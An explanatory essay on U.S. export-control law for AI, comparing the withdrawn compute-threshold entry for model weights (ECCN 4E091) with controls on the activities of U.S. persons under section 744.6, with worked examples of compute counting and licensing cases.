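# Export controls on the activities of U.S. persons as a substitute for technical thresholds on AI systems

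## How U.S. export controls work and where the substitution idea came from

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software, technical knowledge and services may go to foreign countries and foreign people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. One method controls listed items, which BIS describes by properties that an exporter can measure. Another restricts what Americans and American companies may do for certain foreign users, regardless of the item involved.

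AI systems are hard to put on the control list. A capable one could clearly help a foreign army or spy service, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on computing power that foreign data centres rent out, lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses officials fear. But nobody can yet say in measurable terms which systems matter for such purposes, and the same model may plan deliveries for both a supermarket and a brigade. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kevin Wolf (2024) traced part of the trouble to the age of the export control system, which dates from the 1990s, when officials could more easily tell civilian items from military ones.

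Wolf and Emily Weinstein had already proposed in 2023 that officials who could not write a workable threshold for AI might regulate the conduct of Americans instead. They were writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Wolf is a lawyer who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama.

### What a licence does

BIS's *Part 772* defines a licence as the agency's authorisation for an export, a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) "or other regulated activity". The last phrase matters for AI because it lets BIS license activities as well as shipments.

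A company planning a foreign sale first has to find out whether BIS has jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers every item in the United States, every U.S.-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain U.S. parts or come from U.S. technology. "Item" means software and technology as well as goods. The largest exclusion for AI is published material. Software and technology that anyone may obtain without restriction, for instance from a public website, mostly fall outside the EAR.

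Even when U.S. jurisdiction applies, the company needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. If a licence is required, the company must apply and wait for a decision. For some transactions, BIS states in advance whether it will review applications with a "presumption of denial" or case by case. Going ahead without a required licence can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

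Under the EAR, an export can occur without anything leaving the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign employee there, this counts as a "deemed export" to the country of the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can also count if it reveals controlled technology. The rule still depends on the item. If the technology needs no licence for the employee's country, the company can share it with the employee without one.

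### Controls by item, by user and by use

Item controls are based on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit gives the field and whose letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips of the kind used to train AI models, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. BIS tries to write technical descriptions that an engineer can test. For example, its definition of an advanced chip includes a common type of memory chip (NAND) with 128 layers or more, so a manufacturer can count the layers and determine whether its chip meets the definition before it signs a contract.

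BIS wrote an entry for AI models themselves, ECCN 4E091, which covered certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It published the entry in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, and to the rule itself.

An end-user control names the buyer, so it needs no technical description of the goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to send them specified items, often any item under the EAR. Weinstein and Wolf's CSET article gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. BIS listed the firm after alleging that it had tried to acquire U.S.-origin items in support of China's military modernisation. BIS also gave Cambricon a special designation that extends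 the licence requirement to many wholly foreign-made products if their makers used U.S. technology or equipment. The weakness of end-user controls is that officials have to identify the buyer first, so an unlisted front company can keep ordering.

End-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with an item. The United States created the main ones in the early 1990s to cover widely available goods that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Ordinary goods of this kind, such as pumps and computers, were too numerous to list, so the rules cover any item under the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows it will be used in one of those weapons or missile programmes. Practitioners therefore call these "catch-all" controls.

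BIS has since used the same form for AI. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world when the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, and it includes China. (The rule's text uses the term "Super Intelligence", which U.S. agencies have used for all AI since a September 2026 executive order.) Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, added up across the chips involved. An end-use control can thus include a technical threshold, though this one applies to the computing service a customer buys and not to the capability of the model the customer trains with it.

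### Knowledge and the is-informed notice

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. BIS infers that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS guidance also tells companies to look for "red flags", such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's stated business, and to resolve them before shipping.

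Where the exporter has no such knowledge, BIS can still require a licence by sending an is-informed notice, a message that a particular transaction or activity now needs one because it could involve a forbidden use or user. The CSET article gives a hypothetical AI example in which a foreign company plans to transfer a U.S.-origin model that appears on no control list to another firm abroad. BIS suspects that the model will help to develop a missile and tells the company so. The transfer then needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

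*§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, sets out the procedure for U.S. persons. BIS may notify one person or publish a notice to everyone, and an official who gives notice orally must confirm it in writing within two working days. The standard is low because BIS has to conclude only that an activity "could involve" forbidden support, and it need not show that anyone knew. A person who already has knowledge must apply for a license even if BIS has not notified them.

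### Controls on U.S. persons

Unlike the controls described so far, the control on U.S. persons does not require an item under BIS's jurisdiction. BIS lists certain activities of U.S. persons, "wherever located", as a separate ground of jurisdiction, so an American who works abroad with foreign equipment and software can still need a licence.

For this purpose, a U.S. person is any citizen, permanent resident or protected individual (an immigration-law category that includes refugees), anywhere in the world. The term also covers companies organised under U.S. law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California is therefore a U.S. person under the control that governs whether she may advise a project overseas, even though she is a foreign person under the deemed-export rule, which governs whether a colleague may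 show her controlled source code.

Section 744.6 forbids U.S. persons from supporting specified weapons programmes, or the military-intelligence bodies of China, Russia and certain other countries, without a licence. "Support" includes moving goods and performing any service that the person knows may assist the programme. An American who used an AI model to help develop a biological weapon would break the rule regardless of where the work took place or who built the model.

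BIS has applied this reasoning to AI training. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it warned that a U.S. person may need a licence to help train a model for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau if the person knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because the statement sets no minimum size or capability, coverage depends on the model's customer and use, and even a small system trained for a missile programme would count.

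### The 2023 proposal

Weinstein and Wolf wrote when the public was alarmed about ChatGPT and GPT-4 and prominent figures were warning of human extinction. They thought military use was a more immediate danger, and their CSET article is mostly a reminder that the government already had tools to address it. They mention the idea of a substitute for technical thresholds in only one sentence, in a passage about a new statute.

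Congress had earlier let BIS restrict U.S. persons' support for foreign military-intelligence work, which covered only the intelligence arms of armed forces. That statute, section 5589(b) of the annual defence authorisation act of December 2022, extended the authority to support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". Weinstein and Wolf observed that BIS could apply it even to help that relies on open-source AI, which item controls cannot restrict. They suggested that policymakers might use this authority "if and when" they could not write "clear and enforceable technical thresholds" into list-based controls for the AI systems that worried them.

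The proposal covers only help to military, police and intelligence agencies, so it would not apply to an American who builds a homework tutor for Chinese schools. It becomes an option only after officials have tried and failed to write a technical threshold, either because the limit is vague or because it is clear but investigators cannot check whether it has been exceeded.

The State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), already forbid Americans to help foreigners develop or use listed weapons without authorisation, with or without AI. The 2022 authority could extend controls to help with less obviously military tasks, and CSET singled out intelligence and surveillance work for foreign governments of concern. By August 2026, BIS had not put that wider authority into the section, and the eCFR text still covered only military intelligence, weapons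 programmes and certain work on chipmaking.

The article is candid about what U.S. export law cannot do. It lists three kinds of activity that the EAR and ITAR do not or could not reach:

- developing or producing AI, or another unlisted application, where the person neither knows nor has heard from BIS that the work could support a weapon of mass destruction;
- the activities of foreign persons abroad who use foreign-made items outside U.S. jurisdiction;
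- activities that take place wholly inside the United States and involve no foreign person.

Controls on U.S. persons that depend on knowing the end use are hardest to apply to general-purpose AI. An engineer who helps a foreign laboratory build a better model may not know which of the model's thousands of later users will be a weapons institute. The 2022 authority would ease this difficulty where the client is an army or a security service, because the client's identity would then be enough. It would do little about a civilian laboratory that later passes its model on. No rule about U.S. persons can reach a Chinese company that trains its own model with its own staff and locally made chips.

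### Replacing the list or filling its gaps

The proposal has a strong reading and a weak one. In the strong reading, BIS would give up listing AI systems and rely on the U.S.-person control alone. In the weak reading, it would keep list entries for things it can measure, such as chips, and use the U.S.-person control for the rest. The words "if and when" favour the weak reading.

Suppose a firm in a third country lawfully holds a copy of an unpublished American model and wants to sell it to a foreign army. A list entry could stop the sale, because U.S.-origin items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. A rule about U.S. persons would not cover the sale if no American took part, and BIS would have to rely on its end-user and end-use controls. Now suppose an American consultant adapts a freely downloadable foreign model for the same army. BIS has no jurisdiction over the model, so a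 list entry would not help, but a U.S.-person control could require the consultant to get a licence. Neither method covers both cases, which is a strong argument against full substitution even before considering how it would work in practice.

Filling gaps is the more plausible role for U.S.-person controls, but even there they must pass separate tests of drafting, enforcement and cost. The weapons provisions of section 744.6 show that BIS can write a U.S.-person control with no technical threshold. But when BIS used an is-informed notice in October 2022 to restrict American help to Chinese chipmakers, it defined the forbidden work partly by how advanced the chips were. Whether an AI control needs a similar definition depends on how precisely officials can describe the user or the use.

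Even a clear rule on the activities of U.S. persons can be hard to enforce. Advice given over a video call may leave no trace that an investigator would think to look for, whereas a shipment leaves customs papers and a serial number. Proving a violation can also depend on what the adviser knew.

Weinstein and Wolf closed their proposal by warning that regulatory overreach could hurt the competitiveness of U.S. technology, and they presented the use of existing law as a way to avoid it. A year later, Wolf was more pessimistic. He told the commission that the end-use, end-user and U.S.-person controls Washington had imposed on China without its allies had been disruptive but were "quickly becoming ineffective", because no other country had adopted equivalents. Foreign firms could still provide the services that Americans had to withhold. He offered this as anecdote and impression. He was also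 speaking of chipmaking, where Japanese and Dutch companies stood ready to take the business, but his view is still significant because he co-wrote the proposal.

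## Defining a controlled AI system by a number

An entry on the Commerce Control List works only if an exporter can apply it before signing a contract, so it has to rest on a property that the exporter can measure. That property should rise and fall with the danger that concerns officials. The limit also has to remain suitable for years, because rules are slow to amend and companies plan products around them. Developers can measure many properties of an AI model exactly, but the danger that concerns officials is not one of them.

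BIS's first AI entry avoided the difficulty by being narrow. In January 2020 the agency added a temporary entry, ECCN 0D521, to the list for software specially designed to train an image-recognition network to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. The software had to let a user mark examples of an object such as a vehicle, even out their scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them and then find matching objects in new pictures. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. An engineer could check a program against this description, but it didn't cover a program that skipped one of the steps, or a general-purpose model that recognises vehicles along with thousands of other things.

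### The entry for model weights

Five years later BIS tried to describe general-purpose models, this time with a number. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that also set worldwide limits on AI chips, created ECCN 4E091 for the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Operations are the individual multiplications and additions that training requires.

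BIS chose to control the weights because a foreign user can do little without them. Architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, whereas producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily and instantly copy the file anywhere. The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS would presume denial unless the destination was one of 18 partners, such as Japan or Germany, and companies based in those countries could use a licence exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with U.S. technology, but it did not cover customers who only used a model over the internet.

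BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's performance, and performance as a proxy for its danger. It relied on research showing that performance depends heavily on the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the compute spent on training. Developers also set a compute budget before training begins, so the figure is available early. BIS thought a threshold below 10^26 operations would achieve nothing, because weights of models under that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, at or above 10^26, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

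The entry relies on a broader claim than this evidence supports. BIS described a general consensus that compute correlates with performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers constantly change their architectures, data and training methods. The agency called compute a reasonable proxy and committed to considering better measures as they appeared.

### Counting to 10^26

In its counting instructions for the entry, BIS gave the total number of operations needed to train a simple network as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the data set. For language models, developers count D in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each piece of training data. The network performs one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, when making its prediction, and two of each in the backward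 pass, when calculating how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The result is 36 per cent of the limit, so the developer could have exported the weights without a licence under this entry. With the same number of parameters, it would have had to train on nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of active parameters. If the example model activated a tenth of its parameters for each token, the result would fall to 3.6 × 10^24.

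A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records. An investigator who seizes a copy of the weights can determine the number of parameters from the file, but not the number of training tokens. Enforcement would therefore have depended on the exporter's training logs, or on estimates based on which chips the exporter used and for how long.

The formula is also harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers score the attempts and adjust its weights accordingly. BIS counted all the steps of such later training but excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data". Generating the attempts is arguably both a training step and data collection. As reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training, more of the total depends on which reading a company chooses.

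### Open models and a line that only rises

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to published weights, which the EAR mostly do not regulate. BIS also gave policy reasons for excluding them. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, citing small groups that study model safety and small companies that build translation tools on them.

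The entry also limited how much training a company could add to an open model before this exclusion stopped applying. A derived model stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. Suppose a company starts from an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If it adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26 but the new model is still not controlled. If it adds 3 × 10^25, the company needs a licence, provided that the benchmark figure is no higher than 10^26.

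BIS's explanation of the rule, printed ahead of the legal text, gives the first limit as 2 × 10^25 operations, while the entry itself gives 2.5 × 10^25. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations would have been subject to the control under the explanation but not under the entry. The entry is the operative text, and its figure is the more natural one because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. But a rule whose main virtue is precision should not give two numbers for the same limit.

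The benchmark figure came from another exclusion. BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model if an equally powerful open one was available to everyone. It therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than developers would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model. The working limit was the larger of 10^26 operations and the highest value this number had reached. Better open models would raise the limit. More efficient methods would lower the number of operations needed, but BIS provided that the limit would not fall with it, "to provide certainty". A falling limit might have caught models that companies had already exported lawfully.

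Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, and the limit rises to that figure. A year later, improved public methods halve the number of operations needed to match that model, but the limit stays the same. A closed developer can now train a model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to nearly twice as many under the old methods. It can export that model without a licence under the entry, even though the model is well ahead of any open one. BIS had observed that closed developers use proprietary methods to get more capability from the same compute, which would widen the gap further.

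The explanation and the entry also use different measures to compare models. In the explanation, BIS promised to exempt closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one. The entry compares the number of training operations, so a closed model that was trained inefficiently could be weaker than the best open model and still need a licence.

An exporter also could not work out C on its own. The entry called for "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", meaning standard sets of test questions and tasks, without naming any. A company could classify its own model if BIS had published guidance or if the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had issued a technical opinion. Otherwise it had to ask BIS. A company could therefore check its model against the 10^26 figure itself, but the exclusion that moved that figure depended on officials' judgement.

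### Why the same number means less each year

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect by combining public training recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and testing the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or just under 1.9-fold a year.

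The table applies that rate and a faster, illustrative rate to the 10^26 threshold. Each cell shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model that required 10^26 operations at the start.

| Years after the entry | Gain of 1.9-fold a year | Gain of threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
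| 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the slower rate, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about 19 months to catch up with a 10^26-operation model. If it were trained with the methods of August 2026, it could do what the larger model did in January 2025, but its training would still count as 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is rough because Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the limit, and efficiency gains at that scale may not carry over to the largest models.

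Officials would have to lower the threshold every year to keep controlling the same level of danger, but raise it as training runs grew to control only the most advanced models. BIS gave both aims as reasons for ECCN 4E091, and a single threshold cannot achieve both for long.

The pace of AI progress may also change while a rule is in force. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about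 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In natural logarithms, those rates correspond to perplexity falling by about 2 per cent and 14 per cent a year.

The cause is in dispute. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then solved the problem and applied a two-year backlog of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. gw does not insist that this is right. If it is, an operation count would have captured the larger training runs but not the research, and a limit set in January 2025 based on the old trend would have become several years out of date within a few months.

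Users can also improve a trained model's results by letting it work longer on each question, but ECCN 4E091 did not count the compute this uses. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates an acceleration in capabilities to the months when developers began using more compute to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced models that write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, a buyer with enough chips could get more out of exported weights than one would expect from their training compute.

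Developers can use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, to gain capability without repeating all the computation behind it. BIS anticipated this. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

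A hypothetical small model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. A closed model with a trillion parameters, itself trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, generated a fifth of those tokens. Generating them took about 6 × 10^24 operations, since each token needs only a forward pass. The small model's official total includes the operations used to train the larger model and to generate the tokens, so it reaches 1.35 × 10^26 and the small model needs a licence. If the larger model had generated 9 per cent of the tokens, the total would have stayed at 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the limit.

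The sharp cutoff at ten per cent gives developers an obvious target. They could also avoid having the extra compute counted by publishing the generated data first. Even an honest developer might be unable to calculate the total, because companies that sell access to closed models seldom disclose how much compute they used to train them.

### Testing capability or perplexity instead

A capability test would measure something closer to what officials worry about. They could test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a defended network, and control the model if it can do either. The result would not depend on how efficiently the developer had trained the model.

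A legal limit based on a test score would depend on how the examiner ran the test. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML V2, although it found one on its other measures. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The law would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, but a foreign army could use more of each. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Ben Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while loss has remained a good measure of progress.

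A company knows its compute budget before training, but it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and by then it may have promised the weights to a foreign data centre. If a high score means a licence requirement, the company also has a reason to make its model score badly. Somebody else would therefore have to run the test, so the exporter could no longer determine alone whether it needs a licence.

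OpenAI's leaders have proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that this is the thing to track because most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the measure on 30 November 2026, when they proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their plan concerns the pace of development, not exports, but BIS could in principle write perplexity into a list entry.

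Perplexity would correct the main fault of counting training operations, because it falls when methods improve as well as when training runs grow. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a commentator, labelled as from METR, who prefers it to compute alone for the same reason.

A perplexity limit would miss much of a modern model's ability, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning and that ability comes afterwards. Lorica points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. A perplexity limit would treat them as the same. ECCN 4E091, by contrast, counted the operations used for reinforcement learning.

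Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, the article warns that a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the intervening time to find better training methods. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but he was offering to collaborate on shared measures, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports his central point.

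A more basic problem for export control is that OpenAI computed its figures on a private set of its own code, so no other company can find out where its models would fall on that scale. BIS would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, and it would have to keep the text secret while letting exporters use it. Even then, differences in training data would make the results harder to compare. Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text because the models in their study had been trained on different data sets.

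### What a written number is good for

None of these measures tracks danger closely for long, but in law a rough rule that people can follow may work better than an exact one that they cannot. A numerical threshold lets companies know in advance what BIS controls. A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knew before buying any chips that it would not need a licence under ECCN 4E091 to place the weights in a data centre abroad. It did not need to investigate its customers' intentions to know this.

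A numerical threshold also limits BIS's discretion. The agency must treat two companies with the same total training compute alike, whatever officials think of them, and it can change the threshold only by publicly amending the rule. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, requires rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" as well as adaptable. An is-informed notice is adaptable but gives companies much less warning than a published threshold.

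Regular revision can slow the drift. BIS updated its chip thresholds in 2023, a year after introducing them. The January 2025 rule included a limit that rose on a timetable. Approved foreign data-centre operators could install up to 633 million units of chip performance per country in early 2025, rising eightfold by 2027. BIS set these quotas to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It could have given ECCN 4E091 a timetable too, but its forecast might have been wrong.

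Weinstein and Wolf wanted a threshold to be both clear and enforceable. The heading of ECCN 4E091 is clear, but parts of its notes are not. BIS could have enforced the limit far more easily against large American developers with good records than against a foreign company that had distilled its model from someone else's. The entry looks like a workable temporary filter for the biggest closed models, though it never reliably described dangerous AI.

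### The end of ECCN 4E091

No exporter ever had to comply with the entry. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a general compliance date of 15 May, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). On 13 May, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would repeal and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, and on 13 March the reviewing office announced that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier found that the original rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule therefore still required exporters to get a licence, although the government had promised in a press release not to enforce it.

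Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether that press release was itself a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action and so was not ready for review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, and BIS had not submitted it.

BIS finally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. Its press release on the rule did not mention model weights. Morrison Foerster attributes BIS's original retreat to protests from industry and from U.S. partners and allies over the whole 2025 framework, which had put most of the world under chip quotas. Nobody had tested the 10^26 threshold in a licensing decision or an enforcement case, so its removal is weak evidence that a compute threshold cannot work.

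## How the control on U.S. persons works

To apply ECCN 4E091, an exporter would have had to count training operations. Section 744.6 involves no counting. An American considering a foreign contract has to find out who the client is and what the client will do with her help. She can treat paragraph (b), which holds the section's general prohibitions, as a series of questions, and she needs a BIS licence only if the answer to every one is yes:

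1. Is she a U.S. person?
2. Does the work relate to a weapons programme or military-intelligence body that the section lists?
3. Does the work count as "support"?
4. Does she have knowledge of the connection?
5. Is the work free of licensing rules and prohibitions that other federal departments run?

### The listed programmes and users

The eCFR text covers four kinds of weapons work and one kind of military client, each with its own geography.

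| Use or user | Where the control applies | How BIS decides applications |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except those on an exempt list | Denial if the support would make a material contribution |
| Missiles | Country Groups D:4 (missile concerns) and E:2 (unilateral U.S. embargo) | Same |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | Same |
| Whole plants for making certain chemical-weapon ingredients | All countries outside the Australia Group, a club of states that coordinate such controls | Same |
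| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and Country Groups E:1 (terrorism) and E:2 | Presumption of denial |

For nuclear explosives, missiles and chemical or biological weapons, the control covers every stage from design and production to operation, repair and refurbishing. It applies both to an American who uses a model to design a missile and to one who tunes a model to schedule missile maintenance.

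The control applied only to weapons of mass destruction and missiles until January 2021, when BIS added military intelligence. Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. BIS names China's Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example, but any other Chinese unit that fits the definition also counts.

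A military-intelligence end use is work on weapons or other specifically military items intended to support such an organisation. A private contractor that repairs military reconnaissance drones for the bureau would be doing such work, even though it is not an intelligence organisation itself.

Civilian intelligence agencies are not military-intelligence end users. For these agencies, BIS refers readers to section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, which controls exports of items but not services.

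### What counts as support

Support can mean sending an item from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, or facilitating either. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that these provisions concern items not subject to the EAR. Other sections already control those that are. An American in Paris needs a licence to send a French company's model weights to a Chinese military-intelligence unit, but a French colleague could send the same file without one.

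Support also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit a listed use or user. The regulation's examples include buying, storing, servicing, financing, freight forwarding and negotiating. An American bank that knowingly finances a training run for a listed user would provide support even if it didn't handle the model.

The service provision is especially important for AI because a customer can use a computer or a model without receiving either. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, so renting out a chip did not count as exporting it (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). But an American cloud company that knowingly rents chips to a Chinese military-intelligence unit is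 performing a service for a listed user, so it needs a licence under section 744.6 even if nothing crosses a border.

The required knowledge also differs between items and services. A person who moves an item must know that it "will be used" in or by the listed programme or user, while a person who performs a service need only know that the work "may assist or benefit" that programme or user. Since knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, the control can apply to an engineer who is nearly sure that her work could help a missile programme, even if she cannot tell whether it will.

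### Other departments' rules

Paragraph (a) removes from BIS's control any activity that another federal department already licenses or forbids. It gives three examples: the Energy Department's rules on assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, the State Department's ITAR and the Treasury's sanctions. An American who helps a foreign army improve a weapon on the U.S. Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items, needs that department's authorisation but not a BIS licence.

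Work that requires no BIS licence may therefore be lawful, or it may be forbidden under rules that BIS does not administer. A BIS licence also gives no protection against other laws, including criminal statutes.

### Where capability comes in

None of the five questions concerns the capability of the AI system. An American can require a licence to provide a military-intelligence unit with a simple statistical model that predicts printer breakdowns, because the service benefits a listed user, but requires none under this section to adapt the most powerful model in the world for a shoe retailer. It also does not matter whether the model is foreign, open source or, according to Weinstein and Wolf's CSET article, the product of basic research.

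A model's capability can matter once somebody applies for a licence. BIS will deny an application to support weapons work if the help would make a "material contribution", and an official could reasonably consider how capable the model is when deciding whether it would. For applications to support military intelligence, BIS presumes denial whatever the work would contribute.

BIS allows no licence exceptions for the weapons provisions. For military intelligence, it exempts from the licence requirement U.S. government employees and certain contractors who are carrying out an authorised official programme.

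### One engineer and four clients

Suppose a self-employed American engineer who lives in Singapore tunes an open-weight model, training it further on a client's data so that it does a particular job better. A Chinese laboratory published the model, she uses only published methods, and the client supplies the computers, which are in China. The EAR do not cover the model or the methods.

In separate guidance in May 2025, BIS warned that anyone in the world who uses Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without authorisation risks breaking the EAR. BIS presumes that the design or production of these chips violated U.S. rules. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, says that this applies to non-Americans as well and that the presumption will be hard to rebut in practice. Suppose, then, that the client's computers use older chips that don't raise this problem.

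The engineer tunes the model for a retailer so that it recommends products to shoppers. She is a U.S. person performing a service, but an online shop is neither a weapons programme nor a military-intelligence body, so she needs no licence under section 744.6. She would need one if she learned that the retailer was a front for a listed user, or if she deliberately avoided finding out.

The engineer tunes the model to sort satellite photographs for a client she knows is a Chinese army intelligence unit. She needs a licence, and BIS would presume denial. She would also need a licence to tune a model for planning the unit's office rota, because the section covers services that may benefit a military-intelligence end user. If the work helped the unit use a weapon on the U.S. Munitions List, she would have to seek authorization from the State Department instead.

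She tunes the model to forecast how much food and clothing a Chinese army depot will need. The depot is not an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation, so she needs no BIS licence for this work.

Section 744.21 restricts exports to Chinese military users, but only of certain listed items, according to BIS's official overview of part 744, which contains the end-use and end-user controls. The engineer is exporting none of these items. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed extending section 744.6 to military end users, which would have been unnecessary if that section already covered ordinary army units.

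Whether the work needs authorisation could depend on what the depot stocks. A model that plans spare parts for tanks might need authorisation under ITAR. If the engineer knew that the model would schedule missile repairs, the missile provision of section 744.6 would also be relevant, unless the State Department already controlled the work.

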